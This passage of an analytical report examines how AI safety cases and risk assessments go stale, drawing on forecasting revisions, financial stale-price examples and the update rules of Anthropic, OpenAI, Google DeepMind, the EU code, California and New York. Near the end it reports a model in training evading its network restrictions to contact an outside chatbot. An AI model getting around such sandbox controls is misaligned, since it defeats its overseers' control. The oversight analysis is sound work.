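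In 18 days, then, the measured record rose by most of the amount that experts had expected over eight months. Part of this apparent jump reflected a delay in measurement, because Anthropic had published its risk update on that model before the survey opened, but the model's measurement had not yet come out. Forecasters who started from the published record were therefore using an outdated figure. The panel's longer forecast may become outdated just as quickly. The median expert expected a model to reach 8 hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If horizons at 80% kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR now finds for horizons at 50%, they would grow from 3.1 hours in May to 8 hours about five months later.

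The institute also asked the same people the same question twice, which few forecasting studies do. In the summer of 2025 and again in this survey, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The average expert's estimate rose by 0.20 of a level and the average superforecaster's by 0.39. Three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. On this question, the group's nine-month-old answers were still a fair guide to what it thought, even though its short-term forecasts had needed revising within weeks. Nobody can yet say whether the new answers are more accurate, because they are about 2040.

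### Dated scenarios

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people. They included dates and numbers, so they could check it later. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%.

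At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months, and at 90% it would take about 27. A reader who never checked would expect the event about 3 to 13 months too early. The olympiad error was in the opposite direction, but this one came from people who expected much faster progress to begin with, so it reflects their initial expectations more than how forecasts age.

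The two grades also cover different sets of predictions. For the August grading, the group dropped older predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, left out one it could no longer judge, and split its single estimate of how much AI speeds up research into a public and an internal one. Part of the apparent rise from 65% may come from the choice of what to grade. An author who revises a forecast can avoid this by scoring the old predictions again alongside the new ones.

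Several of the scenario's other predictions had not come true by August. As far as the group knew, China had not merged its AI projects and put computing power ahead of other goals. Leading American companies had not become secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The largest miss was public attention. The survey the group had chosen showed no growth in concern, although they thought AI had become more prominent and that they should have picked a better measure. The section on early 2026, about AI taking over coding, had been much closer. Updating the whole scenario with a single speed factor would hide these differences in accuracy.

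The group's direct forecasts have moved quickly as well. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new dates for when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited newly measured models and a faster trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon such a system would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That last change is a judgement about what the evidence means, so an outsider could not have updated the old forecast from METR's latest figures alone.

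In 2025, forecasters tended to move their dates for human-level AI later. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the well-known forecasters it follows moved his date earlier that year, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. People who keep a forecast current may therefore move it later one year and earlier the next, and end up near where they began. Some of that movement could be noise, or both moves could have been reasonable responses to what was known at the time. We can't tell which until we know the outcome and can score the revisions.

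Newspapers made it harder to compare forecasts over time. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others compared the scenario's most likely year with a later median and reported the difference as a change of view. When a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, its most likely year can be years earlier than its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Some of the reported change therefore came from comparing two different measures.

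The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its main predictions on track and one clearly wrong, with two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade. AISI found such models only months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so a developer who had relied on the prediction would have been wrong about who could get dangerous capabilities. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so a reader who sees that evidence can tell that a verdict needs revising before the scorecard is updated.

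## What out-of-date prices show about who pays for delay

A Brier score measures how wrong a neglected forecast was, but it doesn't show who was harmed by the error. In financial markets, economists can often determine both, because when one person trades at an out-of-date price, someone else loses money.

### Fund shares priced from closed markets

A mutual fund pools investors' money and usually sells and buys back its own shares once a day. The price, called the net asset value, is the value of everything the fund owns divided by the number of shares. American funds typically calculate it at 4 p.m. New York time. By then the latest closing prices from Asian exchanges could be 12 to 15 hours old. Anyone who had watched American markets that day had a good idea where Asian prices would open next, and could trade fund shares before the fund's price reflected the change.

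Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, worked through an invented example in the SEC's *April 2001 Letter to the ICI Regarding Valuation Issues* (2001), addressed to the fund industry's trade association:

1. A fund owns $50 million of Asian stocks and has 5 million shares, each worth $10. The stocks fall 10% in Asia, so at closing prices the fund's assets are worth $45 million.
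2. During the American day, futures and related securities rise enough to suggest that the stocks will recover the whole loss. The fund still uses the closing prices and sells its shares at $9. Informed traders buy $10 million worth, or about 1.11 million shares.
3. The stocks recover the next day. The fund now has $60 million, including the traders' cash, and 6.11 million shares, so each share is worth $9.82.
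4. The traders sell and make about $910,000. The long-term holders' shares are worth $9.82 instead of $10, although the stocks are back where they started.

If *P* is the old price, *V* the correct value and *s* the fraction of the fund that the traders end up holding, each share loses:

*s* × (*V* − *P*)

In the example, the traders hold 18% of the fund and the price is wrong by $1, so the loss is 18 cents a share. If nobody had bought at $9, the holders who stayed would have lost nothing from the same error.

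Goetzmann, Ivković and Rouwenhorst (2001), in *Day Trading International Mutual Funds*, tested a simple trading rule on 391 international funds and found that it made large profits. But according to McCabe (2009), in *The Economics of the Mutual Fund Trading Scandal*, they also found that money moving in and out of the funds was causing only minor dilution, meaning loss to the remaining holders. In terms of the formula, the error was large but few people were trading on it.

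*Who Cares About Shareholders?*, by Eric Zitzewitz, gives higher estimates of dilution in international funds, at 0.56% of assets a year in 1998–99 and 1.14% in 2001. Asian closing prices were no more out of date in 2001 than in 1998, so heavier trading on them probably explains much of the increase, though more volatile markets could have contributed.

From 1995, some management companies made deals with the traders. A hedge fund would leave money in one of a company's funds, which earned the company fees, and in return could trade rapidly in another. McCabe estimates that funds with such arrangements returned 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points a year less than comparable funds in the three years before the scandal broke in September 2003. Even the lower figure implies that ordinary holders lost about $10.4 billion a year. Part of that loss was nobody's gain, because the traders' money forced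 managers to trade more and hold more cash. One manager complained that he had spent 28 of 49 trading days rushing to invest new money or raising cash to pay it back. The arrangements may not explain the whole gap, since the same funds still did poorly in 2004, after the deals became public.

A 1968 rule already required funds to fill each order at the next price they calculated after receiving it. This stopped people from trading at the previous day's price, but a fund could comply by calculating a new price from old inputs, much as a developer can publish a new report based on old tests.

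With fair-value pricing, a fund replaces out-of-date inputs with estimates of what its stocks would sell for now, using evidence such as futures prices. In the SEC's example, a second fund does this, keeps its price at $10 and loses nothing. Ananth Madhavan of Barclays Global Investors modelled the overnight returns of 10,000 foreign stocks and found that the method cut traders' profits by 91.7%, according to Financial Advisor. Many funds were slow to use it. Investment Executive's *Mutual funds pricing flaw* reported that more than half the funds in an SEC survey had used it no more than five times during the period studied, and that about 15% had lost at least 2% of their assets to traders.

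The estimates can still be wrong. *Effective Fair Pricing of International Mutual Funds* (2008) found that existing methods improved on Japanese closing prices but left funds open to the same trades. *Sitting bucks* (Choi, Kronlund and Oh, 2022) found that out-of-date prices were widespread in bond funds, whose holdings rarely trade, and estimated that they cost long-term investors about $1.2 billion a year.

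In response, ICI's *Setting the Record Straight on Dilution, First-Mover Advantage, and Financial Stability Risk* reports that dilution in high-yield bond funds averaged only 0.03% to 0.06% a year from 2009 to 2022. The trade association has an interest in a low figure, but both estimates could be right, since 0.04% of $3 trillion is $1.2 billion. Each investor's loss can be too small to notice even when the total is large enough for traders to profit from.

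### Quotes that stay up after the news

A market maker posts one price at which it will buy a security and a slightly higher one at which it will sell. It earns the difference, called the spread. When news changes the security's value, the market maker has to replace both prices before somebody trades at the old ones.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) studies a case in which everybody knows that the quote is old. Futures on the S&P 500 share index trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the futures jump, market makers in New York rush to change their quotes while other firms rush to buy at the old price. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, a market maker racing against many rivals usually loses.

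Suppose ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, are in the race, and the market maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares is 8 cents too low. The market maker loses $80 nine times out of ten, or $72 on average. If 20 ordinary orders of the same size arrive for every such price jump, it must charge an extra $3.60 per order to break even, so investors who know nothing about the race pay for it.

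Faster updating did not solve the problem. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each one hardly changed because the firms chasing old quotes had also become faster. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together at set intervals, such as the tenth of a second they suggest in the 2015 published version. A one-millisecond lead would then be worth about a hundredth as much, and firms that saw the same news would have to compete on price.

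Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages. Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel, so earlier researchers could not see who had lost. The average large British stock had 537 races a day, each worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, and that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

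Old quotes also survive when competition is less intense, because watching for news takes effort. *Market Making with Costly Monitoring* (Foucault, Röell and Sandås, 2003) models Nasdaq dealers who had to honour their quotes automatically for small orders. Day traders often knew less than these dealers, but made money from them by watching public information more closely. In an earlier version of the model, *Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading* (1999), dealers never watch continuously because, beyond some point, the extra effort outweighs the losses it prevents.

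When one dealer in the model updates a quote, the others can protect themselves with less effort by copying it, but the update can also expose them by alerting day traders that their quotes may be old. The published study found less support for the prediction that day traders widen spreads, so the evidence that ordinary investors ended up paying is weaker for Nasdaq than for London.

### Property values that move too slowly

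Large buildings seldom sell, so owners rely on appraisers, who may value a building only once a year. An appraiser who has seen few recent sales has good reason not to abandon last year's figure altogether, because any one sale may have been unusual. A common model of this habit is:

*A*ₜ = *αM*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*A*ₜ₋₁

Here *A*ₜ is the appraised value in year *t*, *M*ₜ is the market value, and *α* is the weight the appraiser gives to current evidence. With *α* at 0.4, an invented building might go through a slump and a recovery like this:

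| Year | Market value | Appraised value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 96.0 | 6.0 too high |
| 2 | 80 | 89.6 | 9.6 too high |
| 3 | 80 | 85.8 | 5.8 too high |
| 4 | 100 | 91.5 | 8.5 too low |
| 5 | 100 | 94.9 | 5.1 too low |

The market fell by 20%, but the appraisals fell by only 14%. The appraisals also make property look safer than it is. If the formula applies to yearly returns and the market's returns are independent from year to year, the variance of the appraised returns is *α*/(2 − *α*) of the true variance. When *α* is 0.4, measured volatility is half the true volatility. *Smoothing in Appraisal-Based Returns* (Geltner, 1991) sets out formal models of this effect and ways to estimate the true figures.

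An analyst who knows *α* can run the formula backwards:

*M*ₜ = (*A*ₜ − (1 − *α*)*A*ₜ₋₁)/*α*

For year 3 this gives the correct value of 80. Assuming an *α* of 0.3 would give 77, and assuming 0.5 would give 82. The right *α* is hard to determine because it changes. *Smoothing in Commercial Property Valuations* (Clayton, Geltner and Hamilton, 2001) found that individual appraisals lagged and that the lag varied with the amount and quality of recent sales evidence, as it should if appraisers are behaving sensibly. Gohs (2025) argues that several sources of error overlap and shift over time, so analysts can hardly recover past market values.

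Who loses depends on how people use the appraisal. If the owner only files it, nobody loses directly. But if a property fund lets investors withdraw at appraised value, someone who leaves in year 2 collects $89.60 for a holding worth $80, and the investors who stay lose the difference. A lender who trusts the smooth record may also lend too much. A series of AI risk ratings could look steady for a similar reason, if each assessor starts from the previous report and only partly adjusts it for new evidence.

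### Revising on a date or when the error grows

A firm can revise its prices at fixed times or whenever they are wrong by more than a certain amount. Suppose its costs rise 1% a month. Revising every six months and revising at a 6% error then lead to price changes about equally often. If costs start rising 5% a month, prices on the six-month schedule are 34% behind costs by the next review, while a firm using the 6% rule revises after about five weeks.

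Argentina provided a good test because its monthly inflation ranged from almost 200% to below zero between 1988 and 1997. In *From Hyperinflation to Stable Prices* (2019), Fernando Alvarez, Martin Beraja and colleagues found that when inflation was low, how often prices changed did not depend on the inflation rate. When inflation was high, prices changed about four times as often for an eightfold rise in inflation. Sellers on a fixed schedule would not have changed prices more often, which suggests that sellers revise prices in response to error when costs change quickly. When inflation is low, the two patterns are hard to tell apart.

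Error-based revision still requires somebody to monitor the error. Some funds combined the two methods. They calculated a price every afternoon, but replaced the foreign closing prices only if a signal, such as a foreign futures index, had moved by a set percentage. In its letter, the SEC accepted such triggers but also told funds to watch continuously for important events. It withdrew the letter in 2022, after adopting a new fair-value rule (SEC, 2020).

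In some cryptocurrency markets, only the people who profit from an out-of-date price correct it. Depositors put two assets into a pool, and a formula sets the price from the amounts in the pool. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) treats such pools as market makers that never update their own quotes.

Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $10,000, and every trade must keep the product of the two amounts constant. The pool's price starts at $100. If the price elsewhere rises to $121, traders buy tokens from the pool until its price is also $121, paying $1,000 for tokens worth $1,100. The depositors lose the $100 difference. If the price elsewhere had risen to $144, they would have lost $400. Roughly doubling the price gap quadruples the loss because traders also buy more tokens. When the pool charges a fee, traders leave its price slightly wrong until correcting it earns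 them more than the trade costs, as *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (2023) explains.

### How far the comparison with safety documents goes

The harm from an out-of-date value depends on who knows it is out of date and can act on it. International funds had large pricing errors for years, but these did little damage until enough traders exploited them. Quotes that were wrong for only a few milliseconds cost investors billions because fast firms were waiting to exploit them. Market makers had the same information as those firms but could not act in time.

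Similarly, some people can know more than a safety document's readers. Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily before the public knew it existed. An attacker who finds a new jailbreak knows that a claim about safeguards is false, perhaps weeks before the developer does. Like the long-term fund holders, the public is exposed to the loss and usually unable to foresee it.

Self-interest may not be enough to make developers keep their documents current. The SEC did not examine funds for this kind of trading before September 2003, partly because its staff thought fund companies already had a financial reason to prevent it. McCabe calculates that they did, since poor returns would cost them more in future fees than the deals brought in, even if nobody found out. At least twenty companies made the deals anyway, usually with senior executives' approval.

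The comparison is weaker on how the harm happens. A fund has to sell at its published price, so the error itself creates the traders' profit. An out-of-date safety case does not itself make an attack on the model more effective. It causes harm by leading managers and officials who rely on it to leave access or safeguards unchanged. The harm it causes is the harm they would have prevented with a current safety case, so it causes none if they would have made the same decision anyway.

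Attackers also do nothing to correct the risk assessment. When traders exploit an old price in a pool, their trades move the price to the right level, and *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that the pool's loss can be seen as a subsidy for this correction. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards has a strong incentive to keep it secret. A developer can offer rewards for reporting flaws, but a criminal may earn more by exploiting one. Funds could also check their estimates against the next morning's opening prices, as the SEC advised. Safety cases have no such daily check, and the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters lasted eleven months.

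Fund losses were also partly reversible. Penalties, repayments and fee cuts in the trading scandal provided $3.7 billion in compensation, though this was well short of the losses McCabe estimates. Deaths from a biological attack can't be reversed. Aquilina and colleagues could estimate the cost of old quotes because races happen hundreds of times a day in a single stock, but catastrophes are too rare for a developer to learn from past losses how much delay is safe.

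Markets have remedies for out-of-date prices besides updating them faster. Batch auctions reduce what anyone can gain from a head start, and *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) compares faster repricing with screening who may trade. A developer that cannot update a safety case quickly could limit who uses the model, or what the model can access, until the update is done. Screening has limits, since funds that charged fees for quick withdrawals reduced traders' profits but did not eliminate them.

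*Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) notes that a depositor can escape a loss by withdrawing from a pool only if the withdrawal goes through before the traders' orders. Similarly, a developer that discovers a serious flaw in its model has to restrict the model before attackers exploit the flaw, and it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

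## Update rules in company policies and in law

The current rules on when AI developers should renew a risk assessment come from the companies' own policies, an EU code of practice, and laws in California and New York. Nearly all of them call for a new assessment without specifying that the old one is no longer valid.

### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, combines a calendar rule with two trigger rules. The calendar rule is a risk report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The triggers require a separate analysis of a single model:

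- When Anthropic publicly releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis of the new model.
- When it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish.

The 30-day period starts when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the internal model, not when staff start using it. The policy sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion, so staff could use a model heavily for weeks before the period begins.

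Both triggers apply only to stronger or riskier models, so they do not require an analysis between reports when a filter fails, a test becomes saturated or the group of users widens. If safeguards change, Anthropic promises to report noteworthy differences from its last description, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". For example, the contractor filters began running in April 2026, and Anthropic reported the eleven-month gap in its August report.

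Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report too. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and Anthropic publishes a version that shows where it has redacted text.

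The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic then asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, far less than the 67 and 83 days METR's reviews of the August report took to appear. It is unclear whether the next report will need such a review. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall pace, while the policy refers to a model that crosses the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

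The policy doesn't specify what happens to a model if its report is late. Staff can report a breach anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on such reports, and an outside party checks compliance with the main procedures about once a year. The company can change the deadline by amending the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect the day the company publishes it.

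From October 2024, an earlier Anthropic policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. The current policy has no compute trigger.

A compute trigger makes reviews more frequent when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold at double the pace. A fourfold increase would then take log 4 / log 9 of a year, or about 7.6 months, at the normal pace and 3.8 months at double the pace. The six-month limit stays the same at either pace. A compute trigger alone would miss most of the fine-tuning gains that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, because they take little compute. That is a good reason to pair the trigger with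 a time limit, as the old policy did.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that have not signed have to show compliance another way.

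The Act's duties for these companies began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These penalties are for breaking the Act. A signatory that misses one of the code's deadlines weakens its evidence of compliance, and the AI Office must then decide whether to act.

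The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has separate update rules for two documents. The Framework describes how a company manages risk across its models. In the Model Report, the company argues that the risks of one model, or several related ones, are acceptable.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. These can be based on time, stage of development, the computing power used to train or run the model, user access, or new tools. The list covers many of the changes that can undermine a safety case, but the code does not limit the gap between trigger points.

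A company must reassess its Framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has been materially undermined. It must also consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. At METR's current doubling time, the best time horizon would grow tenfold in that period. The company must make any update "without undue delay" and give it to the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

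The Framework must also include forecasts of when a company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. Companies sort risks into these tiers by capability. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. These estimates have no review date of their own, so one could go unrevised for a year, even though forecasts of time horizons made in spring 2026 needed revising within weeks.

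A Model Report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. This is one of the code's most useful requirements, because it asks the people who know the argument best to say in advance what would defeat it. For Heron, the company might write that the argument fails if the model completes any intrusion task longer than ten hours. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company has to update the report. The code's other examples of grounds for an update are:

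- a material change in the model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools;
- a material change in how people use it or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model;
- a development that undermines the tests or greatly improves testing methods.

These triggers are much broader than Anthropic's. They do not mention a rival restricting its own model, but a company whose argument depends on a comparison with the rival's model could list such a restriction as a condition.

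If the company is changing a model on the market, it must complete the assessment and the update before customers receive the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The code sets much more exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents, giving a company two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

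For its most capable models on the market, a company also has to update the Model Report at least every six months, with three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, behaviour and access have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as at least as safe as a reference model on every identified risk.

The exception for an unchanged model avoids needless repetition, but it depends on the company knowing that nothing has changed. Heron's weights might be identical after six months while better prompts let it do much more. The company has little basis for using this exception unless it has rerun its tests with current methods. The exception for an upcoming release is sensible if the release is on time, but the code does not specify what happens if it is delayed.

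The AI Office normally receives updated Model Reports unredacted within five business days of their approval. It can allow another 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim report. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Even when reports arrive on time, regulators need enough staff to read them. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. When enforcement began, the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts also suggested reviewing the code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. At the growth rate METR currently reports, the best time horizon would increase about a hundredfold in two years.

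### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must review their published safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

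The law also covers models that a company has not released. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the state in writing. This default interval is shorter than Anthropic's six-month limit or the EU's. But the developer only has to summarise assessments it has made, so the rule does not guarantee new testing each quarter.

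SB 53 can also make a company's own promises binding. A developer's framework must specify what would trigger an update, and California's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its own framework for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised monthly tests in its framework could break the law by missing one. Anthropic says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so its six-month limit would be binding under California law only if its SB 53 framework included it.

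New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act also relies on a yearly review of the developer's framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

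A yearly review may be enough for a framework, which describes procedures, but it is too slow for an inability argument about a particular model. Both states' laws partly make up for this by requiring developers to provide information when they deploy a new model. They don't require this for a model that stays on sale without substantial modification, even if outsiders have learned to do much more with it.

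### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has one framework for its own safety decisions and another for regulators. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code. It covers released models, as well as some models used only internally, which it covers for the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company formally reviews this framework at least every 12 months and must update it if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk.

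OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold release, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

The reviews differ because the main protections change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so its own behaviour matters more. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of past coding work to see how it behaves. Before a public release, the company also re-examines warnings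 from internal use, and outside testers examine the most capable models.

These reviews happen when a model is about to gain access, which is the right time to check whether the old argument still applies. They do not cover what happens while the model stays at one stage. A public model has no further stage to reach, so OpenAI has to rely on monitoring, investigations and its other update rules to notice that an assessment has gone out of date.

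OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. In September, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That could mean a new check for each run, even if the model stays at the research stage. The company called its guidelines an early version and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3, from September 2025, commits the company to updating the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or the company's adherence to it has been materially undermined. The company also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant threshold, and has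 extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Google has also signed the EU code, so the code's six-month rule applies to its most capable models on the market.

METR's comparison of frontier safety policies lists two kinds of timing rules among their common elements: rules for when evaluations must take place, such as before deployment, during training and after deployment, and periodic updates to the policy itself. METR also lists commitments to halt development, but these apply when a dangerous capability appears before the company has protections in place. An old assessment alone would not trigger them.

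### The rules compared

| Rule | What starts an update | Time allowed | Who sees the result | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | The calendar | 3 to 6 months between reports | Board, trust and at least 200 staff in full; public with redactions | Internal reporting; no stated effect on the model |
| Anthropic's single-model analyses | A much more capable release, or a much riskier internal model | On release, or 30 days after the company identifies the internal risk | Public | Internal reporting; no stated effect on the model |
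| EU Framework assessment | 12 months, or signs that the Framework no longer works | Update "without undue delay" | AI Office; public summary where necessary | Possible investigation, orders and fines under the Act |
| EU Model Report | Six months for the most capable models, or signs that the argument no longer holds | "Reasonable" time; before release if the company is changing the model | AI Office; public summary where necessary | As above; a deliberate change has to wait |
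| California's SB 53 | A year since the last framework review, or a new or substantially modified model | 30 days to publish a framework change; model report by deployment | Public; state office for summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A year since the last framework review, or a new or substantially modified model | Yearly; model information by deployment | Public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
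| OpenAI's stage reviews | A planned move to the next stage | Before the move | Staff and leaders; board committee oversees | The model should not move |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A year, or signs that the framework no longer works | At least yearly | Public | No stated effect on the model |

### Which rules make an assessment lapse

None of these rules makes an assessment lapse automatically at a certain age. Suppose the company behind Heron signed the EU code, completed a Model Report in April and misses the October deadline for updating it, and none of the exceptions applies. On 1 November, customers can still use Heron, and managers can still cite the April report. The AI Office could demand documents, test Heron, restrict it or seek a fine, but it would first have to notice the delay and decide to act.

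Several rules stop a company from taking a new step without a new assessment. Under the EU code, the company could not give Heron a new tool that materially increased its capabilities until it had updated the report. Under a policy like OpenAI's, Heron 2 could not move from research to staff use without a review. These rules are partly self-enforcing, because the team that wants to release something has to finish the assessment first. A late periodic report doesn't delay any product, so the pressure to finish it has to come from managers, the board or a regulator.

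The weakness of such rules is that a company can avoid them by leaving the model unchanged. Heron could stay on sale while attackers found new jailbreaks and developed better software for using it, and none of this would count as a new step by the company.

The rules that come closest to making a risk assessment expire take effect only when someone finds a problem. Under the EU code, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it concludes that they are not, or soon will not be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the plan for pausing affected training runs similarly starts when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case. If a company has not looked for problems, its old conclusion that the risks are acceptable still stands.

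日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, before OpenAI described this system, a model in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A company that can stop a model within seconds could follow a strict expiry rule, but it still needs a rule for when to give the order.

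### The dispute over six-monthly reports

While the EU code was still in draft, the industry paper *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected to six-monthly reports on whether companies' frameworks were adequate and whether companies were following them. It called these reports "not risk-based" and said they would divert safety engineers and researchers towards "redundant documentation". The paper asked for updates only when major shifts in a model's risk made them necessary.

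The paper is unsigned, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025. Others may have helped write it. The final code, published that July, requires Framework assessments every 12 months and keeps the six-month interval only for Model Reports on the most capable models. This is much closer to the paper's position, but the paper alone does not show why the drafters changed the interval. Microsoft later signed the code.

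Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. When Anthropic extended its assessment interval from three months to six in 2024, it said the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Writing these reports often takes time from people who would otherwise improve the tests. Reports that repeat old conclusions can also give false reassurance, as the IARPA tournament's evidence on confirmed forecasts suggests.

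But if a company updates only after a "major shift", the company itself has to notice the shift and admit that it is major, and it would also bear the burden of the update. Regulators can easily see that a report is a month late, but they may never learn that staff decided a change was too small to report. Most forecasters in the same tournament hardly updated their forecasts, even though this hurt their scores.

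Small changes also add up. If a developer improves a model's tools five times and each improvement makes the model 20% more capable, the total increase is about 150%. The developer could reasonably describe each step as minor and never trigger an update. Under a rule requiring updates on fixed dates, it would have to compare the current model with the one in the last report and would see the full difference.

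Fixed dates also have limits, because people can review an assessment on schedule and still overlook a risk they haven't considered. In its scheduled February 2026 report, Anthropic missed the gap in its contractor filters because nobody had considered those platforms a source of risk. Trigger rules have the same problem, since nobody was watching for that failure either.

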